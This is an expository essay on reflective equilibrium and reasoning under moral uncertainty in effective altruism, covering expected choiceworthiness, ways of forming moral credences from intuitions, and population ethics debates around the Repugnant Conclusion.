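# Reflective equilibrium in effective altruism and reasoning under moral uncertainty

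## Reflective equilibrium, moral uncertainty, and what each leaves open

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by revising moral principles and judgments about cases against each other until they fit. The term also refers to the method of seeking that state. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable that would remain even if all the non-moral facts were known. The two ideas have largely separate literatures, but they meet in effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and charities who try to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some of the questions they face can't be answered by field trials. A donor may know what a campaign against battery cages costs and how many hens it reaches, and still not know how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a child's. Many effective altruists respond by assigning degrees of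 belief to rival moral views and taking all of those views into account when they act. The theory of moral uncertainty provides rules for doing this, and reflective equilibrium is the obvious method for arriving at the degrees of belief.

### Fitting principles to judgments

Reflective equilibrium began in logic. In 1955 Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference by their fit with the particular inferences we are willing to make, and justify those inferences by their fit with the rules. Goodman admitted that this was circular but considered the circle virtuous. John Rawls applied the method to ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though more philosophers use it than say they do.

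Reflective equilibrium starts with moral judgments a person already holds. Many are case judgments, which are about a particular real or imagined situation and are not first derived from a principle. Others are more general, such as the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust. Rawls wanted to use only *considered* judgments, which people make when they are calm and reasonably well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also proposed discarding judgments made with hesitation. This last filter is questionable. Knight imagines someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint, unconfident pull towards equality and liberty. The filter would discard the judgments that this person might have built on through reflection.

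The person then looks for principles that would explain the judgments, and where the two clash, she gives up or amends one of them. If she keeps the principle and accepts a conclusion that seems plainly wrong, philosophers say she bites the bullet. Any judgment can be revised, and Rawls called even our firmest convictions provisional fixed points. In a *narrow* equilibrium, she matches principles to her initial judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. In a *wide* equilibrium, she has also considered rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from philosophy and the sciences. Rawls and most of his successors have the wide version in mind. Taken literally, it would require her to survey every plausible principle and every argument for it, which Rawls doubted anyone could do.

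*Reflective Equilibrium*, a handbook chapter by Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), illustrates the method with Oona, who believes that hard work deserves a reward, that the state should tax people to provide a good life for everyone, and that nobody should suffer poverty amid plenty. She considers two principles of justice. The first, roughly utilitarian, requires dividing resources so as to maximise total wellbeing. The second, roughly Rawlsian, requires securing fair access to social advantage for everyone and letting people keep what they deserve under rules that most benefit the worst off. The utilitarian principle fits her view of taxation but clashes with her belief in desert, while the Rawlsian one fits desert but allows some people to be poor through their own choices. So far the exercise is narrow. It becomes wide when Oona recalls her belief that determinism is true and rules out moral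 responsibility, which counts against desert and so in favour of the utilitarian principle. However, she trusts her ethics more than her metaphysics, and she comes across an argument that people can be entitled to what they have without deserving it. She ends with the Rawlsian principle, reworded in terms of entitlement, and the more modest belief that taxes should pay for education and healthcare.

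Someone else could have started from Oona's list and given up desert instead. Rawls conceded that even one person might reach different equilibria, depending on where she began and how her reflection went. Critics add that a bad enough starting point can survive the whole process. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine a person in perfect equilibrium who believes he should kill at random. Yuri Cath replies that one mad judgment would not survive, and that such a person would need a whole web of them. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since people have held webs of bad moral judgments before. Kauppinen and Hirvelä conclude that coherence alone cannot justify a moral belief, and that the starting judgments need some credibility of their own, which coherence can then increase. If careful people can reach different equilibria, each of them has some reason to doubt that their own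 is the right one.

### Being unsure about morality

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a pleasant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know these facts and still not know whether she is obliged to buy the nets, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. Her moral credence that she is obliged, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, might be 0.3. It need not be precise, and MacAskill and colleagues expect their conclusions to apply also to people whose credences are vague.

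Why not simply make up one's mind? Their answer begins with the difficulty of ethics. A moral view rests on many subtle distinctions, on intuitions across many thought experiments, and on a judgment about how far simplicity should count against intuitive plausibility. An error at any one of these points can change the view radically, and upbringing, peers and self-interest push people into errors they do not notice. Disagreement gives a further reason for doubt. On many questions equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people differ, and any of them may have evidence or arguments the others lack. (On some questions they hardly differ at all, and high confidence that it is wrong to kill an innocent adult is quite in order.)

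The argument from overconfidence draws on psychology experiments. When subjects claimed to be 98% certain of something, they were wrong about 30% of the time, and when they put the chance of error at one in a million, they were wrong 13% of the time. Experts did no better than laypeople. The questions had checkable answers, so extending these results to ethics, where nobody can score a theory as right or wrong, is an inference. MacAskill and colleagues suggest an indirect check: someone who is 99% confident in utilitarianism and an egalitarian a year later was probably overconfident. The inference seems sound enough, but this argument, like the other two, pushes credences away from 0 and 1 without fixing a number in between. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in utilitarianism can accept all three arguments as readily as someone with a credence of 0.8.

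### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

In the book's framework, a decision-maker must take exactly one of several options and has credences in several moral theories. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for it according to that theory. The problem is to rank the options by what MacAskill and colleagues call appropriateness, the order in which a rational and morally conscientious person with those credences would prefer them. The most appropriate option may not be the one that is in fact right. For example, Jane would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally, and thinks animal welfare probably has no moral weight. There is something wrong with her ordering the foie gras, even if she is right about animals.

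In an invented case, a donor chooses between grant A, which raises the incomes of poor farmers, and grant B, which raises them slightly less but also gets the farmers' hens out of cages. She has credence 0.8 in theory T1, on which only human welfare counts, and 0.2 in theory T2, on which hens count heavily. On T1, A scores 10 and B scores 8. On T2, A scores 0 and B scores 50. (The zero is only a reference point, because adding the same amount to both T2 scores would not change the ranking.) If the donor follows the theory she finds more likely, she picks A.

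Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means choosing the option whose choiceworthiness, averaged over the theories and weighted by credence, is highest. For an option X,

EC(X) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(X)

where C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ and CWᵢ(X) is the choiceworthiness of X on that theory. Grant A gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and grant B gets 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 50 = 16.4, so under MEC the donor picks B. Write p for her credence in T2. Then B wins whenever 8(1 − p) + 50p is greater than 10(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1/26, or about 3.8%. A donor 96% sure that hens count for nothing would still fund the hens.

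Sensitivity to how much is at stake under each moral theory can seem sensible, since people wear seat belts although they do not expect to crash. It can also seem worrying, because a theory that assigns large enough values to outcomes will determine the decision even for someone nearly certain that the theory is false. Philosophers call this effect swamping, and Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, observes that it is the same feature as sensitivity to stakes.

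Following the favourite theory has worse problems. One is that the verdict can depend on how finely theories are divided. Suppose Sophie can kill one person to save ten, and has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory that forbids the killing. Utilitarianism is her favourite, so on this approach she should kill. She then learns that there are two slightly different versions of utilitarianism, which agree about this case, and she gives each a credence of 0.3. Her favourite theory is now the one that forbids the killing, although she has learned nothing that bears on the choice. MEC avoids this problem because the two versions together have the same weight as the original theory.

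Choosing the option most likely to be right is also a poor rule. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Giving Anne the whole vial would yield 50 units of welfare, giving it all to Charlotte would yield 100, and splitting it would yield 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Splitting the drug comes second on both views, so she can be certain it is not the best option. Yet its expected choiceworthiness is 73.5, against 50 for either alternative, and it is hard to imagine a conscientious doctor doing anything else.

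### The analogy with factual uncertainty

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) applies expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, to moral uncertainty, with moral theories in place of states of the world. The argument for doing so is that we use the same decision theory for the weather and for elections, so anyone who wants a different one for ethics needs to justify it. Fundamental moral truths, unlike tomorrow's weather, are necessary and have no chances attached, but this doesn't justify a different theory, because we can sensibly bet on necessary truths we are uncertain about. For example, someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π would sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7.

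A more serious objection concerns motive, and MacAskill and colleagues consider it the strongest their project faces. A doctor who hedges between two diagnoses cares about her patient, but someone who hedges between two moral theories seems to care about being in the right, whatever that turns out to be. The philosopher Brian Weatherson regards this as a kind of fetishism, because he thinks a good person cares about helping the needy and keeping promises, and not also about rightness itself.

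MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares both about suffering for its own sake and about whether she is acting wrongly. Without the second concern, she would have no motive to change when she discovered that her moral views had been mistaken. They also draw on Weatherson's concession that one may reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly or a case of free riding. People can then be unsure which of these more specific values matter most, and can hedge between them without caring about rightness itself.

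This seems acceptable as a defence of the question, but it does not establish MEC as the answer. It also makes whether hedging is rational depend on how much a person cares about morality. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, but add that anyone who runs a grave moral risk without caring still acts as no conscientious person would. Makins would build the dependence into the formula by replacing the value an option has on a theory with how much the person would desire that option, supposing the theory is true. Makins argues that this avoids swamping, but it also brings self-interest into the calculation alongside morality.

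### Putting rival theories on one scale

The donor's calculation assumed that a unit of choiceworthiness on T1 equals a unit on T2. Dividing both T2 scores by 100 leaves T2 the same theory, with the same ranking and the same proportions between differences. But B now scores 0.5 on T2, and its expected choiceworthiness falls to 6.5, below A's 8. Neither theory determines which set of numbers to use, so the donor needs an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how much is at stake on one moral theory relative to another.

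MacAskill and colleagues show how much this can matter with two versions of the view that all animals are equal. Suppose, very crudely, that ordinary morality gives a unit of human welfare 10,000 times the weight of a unit of animal welfare. One version raises the weight of animal welfare to equal that of human welfare, and the other lowers the weight of human welfare to equal that of animal welfare. The lower rows of the table give the resulting scores for a diner who would rather eat chicken.

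| | Ordinary morality | All animals equal, version 1 | All animals equal, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of human welfare | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| One unit of animal welfare | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Eating chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Eating vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

If the diner divides her credence between ordinary morality and version 1, MEC favours the vegetarian meal once her credence in version 1 exceeds about 0.9%. With version 2 the threshold is about 98.9%, even though the two versions agree completely about how animals compare with humans. Dividing her credence between the two versions does not produce a compromise. With 50% in ordinary morality, 45% in version 2 and only 5% in version 1, MEC still favours the vegetarian meal because of version 1. MacAskill and colleagues regard both versions as legitimate theories, and leave the question of how much to believe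 each largely to first-order ethics, the study of what is right and wrong.

Sometimes no comparison between theories seems possible. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, but it is unclear whether they care more than utilitarians about the badly off or less about everybody else. For theories like these, which measure differences in choiceworthiness but share no unit, the book recommends variance voting. This method rescales each theory's choiceworthiness scores to the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean) and then applies MEC, with the aim of giving equally credible theories equal influence. The result can depend heavily on the range of options used for rescaling. If it included only the donor's two grants, B's lead on T2 would shrink to the size of A's lead on T1, and A would win because T1 has the higher credence. MacAskill and colleagues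 compare versions of the voting rules that rescale across all decision situations, which allows for a theory on which this choice is momentous and most others are trivial.

Other theories only rank options. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help, but it hardly makes sense to ask by how much. The recommended method for such theories is the Borda rule, borrowed from voting theory. In its simplest form, for rankings without ties, an option earns one point under each theory for every option ranked below it. One multiplies these points by one's credence in the theory and adds up the results across theories. Suppose a judge can convict an innocent man to appease a mob, order a retrial, or acquit him and cause a deadly riot. She has credence 0.35 in a theory that ranks the options in that order, 0.34 in one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and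 0.31 in one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. If she followed the theory in which she has the most credence, she would convict, which is the worst option under the other two theories, and these together have 65% of her credence. The Borda rule favours the retrial, which gets 1.34 points, compared with 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction.

### The missing credences

All of these rules take the credences as given. MacAskill and colleagues say in their introduction that, apart from a short case for being reasonably unsure, they do not discuss what credences one ought to have in first-order moral theories. Their conclusion lists a reasonable credence distribution as a topic for further work, and even their chapter on the value of moral information assumes that one already has credences. By their own account, this omission matters a good deal. Vegetarianism looks like the safe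 choice under moral uncertainty until one gives some credence to the total view, which ranks populations by the sum of their members' wellbeing. Buying beef causes farmers to raise more cattle, and if the cattle have good lives, abstaining may be the mistake. Whether it is depends on how plausible one finds the total view.

Reflective equilibrium is the usual way to settle such questions of plausibility, but its classic form doesn't produce degrees of belief. Goodman's procedure ends with rules that we keep or amend and inferences that we accept or reject. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, define the target as agreement between a person's commitments and a systematic set of principles, with no reference to degrees of belief. Rawls did use confidence to decide which judgments to admit, and Oona used it to decide whether to revise her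 ethics or her metaphysics. Kauppinen and Hirvelä even list adjustment guided by credences as an option in a scheme that generates 256 variants of the method. But Oona ends by accepting a principle, and her list of revised beliefs doesn't show how close the utilitarian rival came. If she enters her principle into MEC with a credence of 1, the sum has a single term and she is back to following her favourite theory. The donor with the two grants has the same problem. Reflection may lead her to accept T1, on which only human welfare counts, but she should fund grant A if 3% of her credence remains with T2 and grant B if 5% remains.

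## How judgments about cases and principles become credences

The donor choosing between the two grants needs a credence in T2, but fitting principles to cases has given her only a verdict for or against it. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013) derives credences from the same cases and principles by treating moral theorising as curve fitting, a standard problem in the philosophy of science.

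### Theories as curves

A scientist who measures one quantity against another gets a scatter of points and looks for the curve behind them. She can always draw a curve through every point, but it will usually predict new points badly because it fits the errors in her measurements as well as the pattern. A straight line that misses a few points may do better. On the Bayesian approach, she gives each candidate curve a prior probability, based on what she knew before taking the measurements, and estimates how her instruments go wrong. She multiplies each prior by the curve's likelihood, which is the probability of getting these measurements if that curve were true. Then she rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

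In ethics, moral theories are like curves fitted to data, and intuitions are like the measurements. Beckstead means this literally, and he counts intuitions about general principles as data along with judgments about cases. A person's priors depend on her views about what morality is, how much weight she gives to simplicity, and her hunches about which theories are likely to be true. The more error she expects in her intuitions, the less weight she should give to how well a theory fits them and the more she should give to her priors. If measurements were perfectly accurate, a single missed point would refute a curve, but if the instrument showed a 6 whatever happened, she would have to rely on her priors alone.

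Beckstead answers the objection that ethics, unlike science, does not rest on observation by arguing that the same reasoning works in mathematics. A student who can't prove that every differentiable function is continuous can still test functions one at a time. If her test fails 20% of the time, she should give each result less weight.

In a constructed example, a person considers just two theories and ten case judgments. The complex theory matches all ten judgments, and the simple theory matches eight. Before looking at the cases, she thought the simple theory ten times as likely as the complex one. Each judgment is right with probability r, independently of the others. If the simple theory is true, eight judgments are right and two are wrong, which has probability r⁸(1 − r)². If the complex theory is true, all ten are right, which has probability r¹⁰. The final odds on the simple theory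 are therefore

10 × r⁸(1 − r)² / r¹⁰ = 10 × ((1 − r) / r)²

With r = 0.9, the odds are 10 to 81, which gives the simple theory a credence of about 11%. With r = 0.6, the odds are 40 to 9 and its credence is about 82%. The two theories are equally probable when r is about 0.76. Two people with the same priors and the same intuitions can therefore favour opposite theories because one of them trusts intuition more.

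The result also depends on whether the errors are independent. Beckstead imagines a compass that errs at random, as often to the left as to the right, so that many readings average out to north. He contrasts it with one set to hover around an earlier reading, where more readings mostly repeat the original error. If a shared bias produced both of the judgments that the simple theory misses, they count as one piece of evidence. With r = 0.9, the odds become 10 × 1/9, and credence in the simple theory ends at about 53% instead of 11%.

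Beckstead advises judging a theory on whole classes of cases, because philosophers can produce dozens of variants of one counterexample, and if a common bias lies behind them, the variants add almost no evidence. He has seen philosophers reject utilitarianism mainly because they felt that no number of headaches could be worse than a death. In his view, nobody who thought the theory had much in its favor should have found that objection very convincing by itself. Failures in several unrelated kinds of case would be much stronger evidence against the theory.

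He allows that one counterexample can sometimes be enough. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average wellbeing. Derek Parfit compared a hell full of people in agony with one containing the same people plus many more who suffer slightly less. The average is higher in the second hell, so the theory ranks it as better. People drawn to the theory had been thinking about trade-offs between quality and quantity among the well off, and had never meant to endorse this ranking. Almost everyone is also confident that adding miserable lives makes things worse.

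### How often intuitions go wrong

Beckstead draws some of his evidence that intuitions err from history. People were once confident, and badly wrong, about the treatment of slaves, women, children and religious dissenters, and it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to be mostly free of such mistakes. Among philosophers, Aristotle endorsed slavery, and Kant defended appalling views about women and about children born out of wedlock. Because these errors were systematic, nobody could have exposed them just by considering variations on familiar cases.

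Beckstead also draws on psychology experiments. In one, people would pay essentially no more to spare 90,000 people a kidney stone than to spare 9,000. In another, they preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. Training in philosophy seems to offer little protection against bias, since philosophers' verdicts on moral test cases shift with the order in which they read the cases. Warning people about a bias doesn't help much either, because they tend to conclude that they suffer from it less than others do.

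Some confident judgments also contradict each other. In a paradox from the philosopher Larry Temkin, two people receive painful but non-fatal shocks for nine years. Doubling the number of victims while shortening the shocks by a tenth seems to make things worse. After 199 such steps, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ people each suffer for about a fifth of a second, which seems much less bad than two people suffering for nine years. These judgments cannot all be true if "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

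None of this evidence yields a value for r. The kidney-stone result came from people who were not considering both numbers at once, and Beckstead notes that such errors tend to shrink when people quantify the options and compare them side by side. Reflective equilibrium involves such comparisons, so considered judgments may be more reliable than the ones psychologists record. Temkin's paradox is harder to explain away because the conflicting judgments survive reflection, but it shows only that at least one of them is false.

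### What a counterexample can do to a theory

If a theory T entails that a judgment J is false, T and J cannot both be true. Their probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, which gives a coherence bound:

P(T) ≤ 1 − P(J)

Someone who is 95% sure that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with his organs can have at most 5% credence in a theory that requires the killing. The limit on a theory T depends on the person's credence in the conflicting judgment J after she has taken everything into account, including how well T handles other cases. A counterexample alone may therefore not justify rejecting T. Beckstead points out that if J comes from a process that is right 60% of the time, T is limited to 40% only if there is no other evidence. In the constructed example with r = 0.6, the judgments that the simple theory misses are true only if the complex theory is. Credence in those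 judgments ends at 18%, so the simple theory can have at most 82%, which is exactly the credence it has.

If several judgments contradict theory T, P(T) can be no higher than the probability that all of them are mistaken. Suppose two such judgments each have a final credence of 0.6. P(T) is then at most 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if the judgments are independent, and at most 0.4 if they are either both right or both wrong.

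For someone who thinks in degrees of belief, biting a bullet involves lowering her credence in J. If she claims a credence of 0.5 in T, the bound requires her credence in J to be 0.5 or lower. If she can't lower it that far, her credence in T is lower than she claimed. The bound does not determine which of the two credences she should revise.

### Principles and cases nobody had thought of

Beckstead's method requires assigning every theory a prior before considering the evidence. But people often judge cases first and only later think of a principle that would explain their judgments. In the doctoral thesis *Bayesian Variations*, Vallinder (2018) builds a formal account of reflective equilibrium that allows for this.

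Standard Bayesian updating assumes a fixed list of claims. On learning E, a person replaces her credence in each claim A with her old credence in A given E. Vallinder thinks this works for some moral learning, such as when a trusted person says that an act is wrong. But it does not cover new thought experiments. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's case, you wake to find that strangers have connected a famous violinist to your kidneys, and he will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Someone who has never come across this case has no credence, not even a vague one, in the claim that you must stay connected. The same is true of a principle she has never considered. Vallinder describes first considering such a claim as awareness growth.

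One proposed constraint on awareness growth is Awareness Rigidity:

P⁺(A | Ω) = P(A)

Here P⁺ stands for her new credences and Ω for the possibilities she already recognised. When a new principle only divides the old possibilities more finely, the rule leaves all her earlier credences unchanged. But then thinking of a principle could never change her mind about a case, and allowing such changes is much of the point of reflective equilibrium. Vallinder therefore has her revise in two steps. She first adds the principle and keeps her old credences, since the principle is supposed to account for them. Later she reflects on the principle and revises her credences, perhaps by Jeffrey conditionalisation, a rule for updating when a credence shifts without reaching certainty.

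Suppose the donor has credence 0.7 that battery cages are wrong. She then hears the principle that equal suffering matters equally, whoever suffers, and takes it to entail that the cages are wrong. At first she gives the principle a credence of 0.2 and keeps her credence about the cages at 0.7. Her credence that the cages are wrong, given that the principle is false, is then (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.625. An argument later persuades her to raise her credence in the principle to 0.4, which raises her credence that the cages are wrong to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.775. But the theory did not determine the 0.2 she started with, and any starting credence up to 0.7 would have been coherent.

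On Vallinder's definition, a person is in probabilistic reflective equilibrium if her credences cover both case judgments and principles, and she could extend them to a complete set of probabilities without changing any she already has. This requirement is weak. Vallinder notes that someone who divides her credence evenly among ten very different theories would meet it, and he suggests that a stricter version could require a stably high credence in one theory. This spread is not a problem for a donor who uses MEC, since MEC is designed for people who are divided between theories. But two people can also start with the same credences, meet the same new principle and end up far apart without either being irrational, which is more worrying. Vallinder admits that his account leaves the process "rather unconstrained", and adds that perhaps this is as it should be.

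He also thinks it absurd to imagine someone with a credence of 0.345716 in utilitarianism, and suggests that moral credences may often be imprecise. A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. If the donor can say only that her credence in T2 is between 10% and 40%, she should still fund grant B, because B is the better choice under MEC at any credence above 3.8%.

### System and common sense

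If people should trust their judgments about cases less, they may want to rely more on general principles. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, argues for this under the name "future-proof ethics". He wants to make decisions that would still look good after much more moral progress. He argues that common sense has a terrible record by this standard because it consists largely of intuitions that people pick up from those around them, which is how people once came to approve of slavery and wife-beating.

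Karnofsky would instead derive moral views from a few principles, which one can examine closely for the influence of convenience, fashion or disgust. His main candidates are that every being capable of pleasure or suffering counts, and that one should weigh all benefits and harms on a consistent scale, so that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. Together they suggest that factory farming could be more important than many more intuitively appealing causes. He endorses the system only with reservations, and in practice he compromises between it and more conventional ethics.

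The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham called for equal rights for women, the decriminalisation of homosexual acts and the protection of animals long before most people accepted them. Vallinder suggests counting such positions as correct predictions of a moral theory, and Kant's claim that husbands possess their wives much as they possess objects as an incorrect prediction of his. However, the contrast may reflect the two men's temperaments rather than their theories, and a fair test would have to cover everything they defended. James Fitzjames Stephen was also a utilitarian, but he wrote a book attacking John Stuart Mill's views on liberty and the equality of the sexes.

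The principles rest on intuitions too, which is a problem for Karnofsky's argument. JamesÖz (2022), in *What you prioritise is mostly moral intuition*, suspects that many effective altruists choose their causes largely by intuition, since no trial can settle whether extending lives matters more than improving them. He quotes the philosopher Michael Plant's remark that "all disagreements in philosophy ultimately come down to intuitions". Beckstead himself thinks that judgments about principles, like those about cases, are less reliable than most people believe. Even the claim that earlier generations went wrong relies on present-day intuitions, and a medieval Christian might see the same history as moral decline. Distrusting intuitions in general would also weaken the priors. If the person in the constructed example came to doubt her preference for simplicity and cut her prior odds from 10:1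 to 2:1, her credence in the simple theory would end at 47% instead of 82% when r = 0.6.

The best reply is that we can distrust some judgments more than others. Psychologists have found specific biases, such as insensitivity to large numbers and greater sympathy for identifiable victims. These could easily make a distant stranger's death seem less important than it is, but it is harder to see how they could produce the belief that pain is equally bad wherever someone was born. A person can also spend longer examining each of a few principles than each of hundreds of judgments about cases.

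This seems right, but it justifies discounting a judgment only when there is evidence that a bias lies behind it, not discounting all case judgments. Long scrutiny also doesn't always settle whether a principle is true. Karnofsky's claim that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm conflicts with one of the judgments in Temkin's paradox, and philosophers still disagree about which to give up. Relying on a system has its own risk, because someone who derives all her verdicts from one mistaken principle will repeat the mistake wherever she applies it.

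### What a moral credence is about

If there are moral facts, a credence of 0.2 in T2 is a credence of 0.2 that hens count heavily. Lukas Gloor, who thinks there probably are no such facts, proposes in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that a person can instead be uncertain about her idealised values, meaning what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed. He imagines her reflecting in a comfortable retreat, with expert advice and the chance to experience other lives in simulation. A credence of 0.2 in T2 would then be a credence of 0.2 that such reflection would lead her to T2.

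However, the result might depend on which arguments she heard first, who she spent time with and when she decided to stop. If different runs of the process would lead her to different values, and nothing else about her settles which are hers, Gloor calls her values under-defined. Suppose she would arrive at T2 in a fifth of the runs and at T1 in the rest. Even if she knew these proportions exactly, she might not know what to do, because there would be no hidden answer for her credence to be about. Giving weight to both theories would then be a way of coping with indecision, and the analogy with betting on an unknown digit of π would no longer support MEC. Gloor quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's line "you must actively create yourself" and concludes that people must at some point commit to certain values.

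Non-cognitivists think that moral judgments are desires, or something like them, rather than beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this makes moral uncertainty surprisingly hard to explain. Moral judgments vary in certitude (how sure the person is) and in importance (how much value or moral weight she ascribes to something). For example, someone may doubt that autonomy has great value but be nearly sure that bodily pleasure has moderate value. A desire varies only in strength, so it cannot represent both certitude and importance. MEC requires both, because it multiplies credence by choiceworthiness.

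The philosopher James Lenman suggests that someone who wonders whether lying is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of herself, perhaps better informed and cleverer, would disapprove of it. MacAskill and colleagues object that she could be certain what this improved self would say and still doubt whether that self was right. Gloor's idealised values would face the same objection if they were meant as an analysis of moral uncertainty, but Gloor proposes them as a replacement for that concept and can accept losing some of what people ordinarily mean by moral doubt.

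Michael Ridge makes certitude depend partly on how strong a person's desire to follow an ideal adviser is relative to her other desires. This has the odd result that falling in love could make her less sure that lying is wrong, merely by strengthening some of those other desires. Andrew Sepielli separates how sure a person is from how wrong she thinks an act is, using Mark Schroeder's idea that to think an act wrong is to "be for" blaming people for it. Someone who is sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming tax evaders weakly. But depression can weaken such attitudes without making anyone less certain about right and wrong.

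MacAskill and colleagues do not claim to rule out every non-cognitivist account. *Attitudinal ambivalence* proposes that moral doubt is the degree to which a person holds conflicting attitudes towards the same thing. Ambivalence, like doubt, comes in degrees and changes over time. This leaves open how an ambivalent person should act, and MEC applies only if degrees of ambivalence behave enough like probabilities to serve as weights.

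## Population ethics: accepting a counterintuitive conclusion or trusting the case

Population ethics compares outcomes that differ in how many people ever live, or in who they are. Donors face it when deciding how much to spend on preventing human extinction, since most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet. Principles and case judgments have proved especially hard to reconcile here. In 1984 Derek Parfit showed that a few principles almost everyone accepts lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Parfit could not accept it, and most philosophers still reject it. The total view entails the conclusion, because enough small amounts of wellbeing add up to more than any large amount. But rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the conclusion, since Parfit's argument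 does not assume that view.

### From A to Z

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) derives the Repugnant Conclusion from three premises. Huemer measures wellbeing on a scale where lives above 0 are worth living, and he compares worlds only by their wellbeing, leaving aside values such as justice and knowledge.

| World | Who lives there | Total wellbeing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
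| A+ | The same million at 101, plus 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

According to the Benign Addition Principle, a world is better if everyone in it gains and new people with lives worth living join them. So A+ is better than A. The second premise, Non-anti-egalitarianism, holds that if two worlds have the same population, the one with higher total welfare, higher average welfare and a more equal distribution is better. So Z is better than A+. By transitivity, Z is better than A.

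The argument also works with figures other than 3. If everyone in Z had a welfare level of 0.01, Z would need just over 10 billion people, and A+ would need smaller gains. The same steps work whenever Z's total exceeds A's, which is why Huemer also accepts the total view.

He defends benign addition by considering what each person would want. The original million each gain a point, and the newcomers would rather live at 1 than not at all, so nobody has a selfish reason to prefer A. Even someone who thinks merely possible people don't count should agree, because the original million are still better off. The equalising step could fail only if equality were bad in itself, which hardly anyone believes. He defends transitivity by pointing out that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with her original option and less money.

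### What each way out costs

Average utilitarianism blocks benign addition because the newcomers lower the average from 100 to 2. But it also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding miserable people can be better than adding happy ones. One extra person at −10 would lower world A's average by about 0.0001, while a million extra people at 1 would lower it by 49.5.

Critical-level theories count a life as an improvement only above some threshold, say 10, so adding the lives in Z is no improvement. John Broome argues that lives below the threshold must then make the world worse. A life at 1 would count as −9 and a life of torment at −100 as −110, so 13 million lives barely worth living would be worse than a million lives of torment. In variable-value theories, each extra life counts for less as the population grows. The value of having a child then depends on how many ancient Egyptians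 lived and how happy they were, which Parfit thought absurd.

Parfit's own solution was perfectionism, which rejects the equalising step. On this view, a change is for the worse if the world loses one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, however much people gain from it. Yet Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, and other composers are only slightly inferior to Haydn, so it is hard to see where a difference in quality becomes too large for any gain to make up for. The view, which Parfit himself sometimes found crazy, could also rank letting a few people hear Mozart above food and medical care for millions.

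Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin deny that "better than" is transitive. They think no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy, even though a longer duration can make up for the small loss of intensity at each step from ecstasy to mild pleasure. Huemer replies that the intuition fades if the ecstasy lasts one second and the mild pleasure a thousand years. Jan Narveson argues that Z can be better than A only if it is better for someone. By that standard, slightly benefiting everyone alive while creating ten billion people in constant agony would be an improvement, because the ten billion would otherwise have had no wellbeing to compare with their agony.

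An undiscovered theory is unlikely to avoid all counterintuitive conclusions. Greaves (2017) explains in *Population axiology* that philosophers have proved, for several lists of attractive conditions, that no theory can satisfy every condition on the list. Greaves concludes that the choice between theories seems to be about "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up".

### Giving up the verdict

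Huemer accepts the counterintuitive conclusion that Z is better than A. He thinks a judgment about a case is a good candidate for revision if it conflicts with firm and widely shared intuitions, some bias would explain it, several independent arguments count against it, little else supports it, and the opposite view has a simple explanation. In his view, the judgment that Z is worse than A meets all five criteria.

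Huemer's simple explanation is that lives worth living are good, and more of a good thing is better. Extra money matters less to the rich only because it adds less to their wellbeing, and this reason can't apply to wellbeing itself. In one of his independent arguments, a couple is considering a third child who would make them slightly worse off. A friend could reasonably advise against having the child. But if they had her, it would be outrageous for the friend to say twenty years later, with their happy daughter Sally at the dinner table, that it would have been better if she had never existed. He trusts the second reaction and thinks the first neglects people who do not exist yet.

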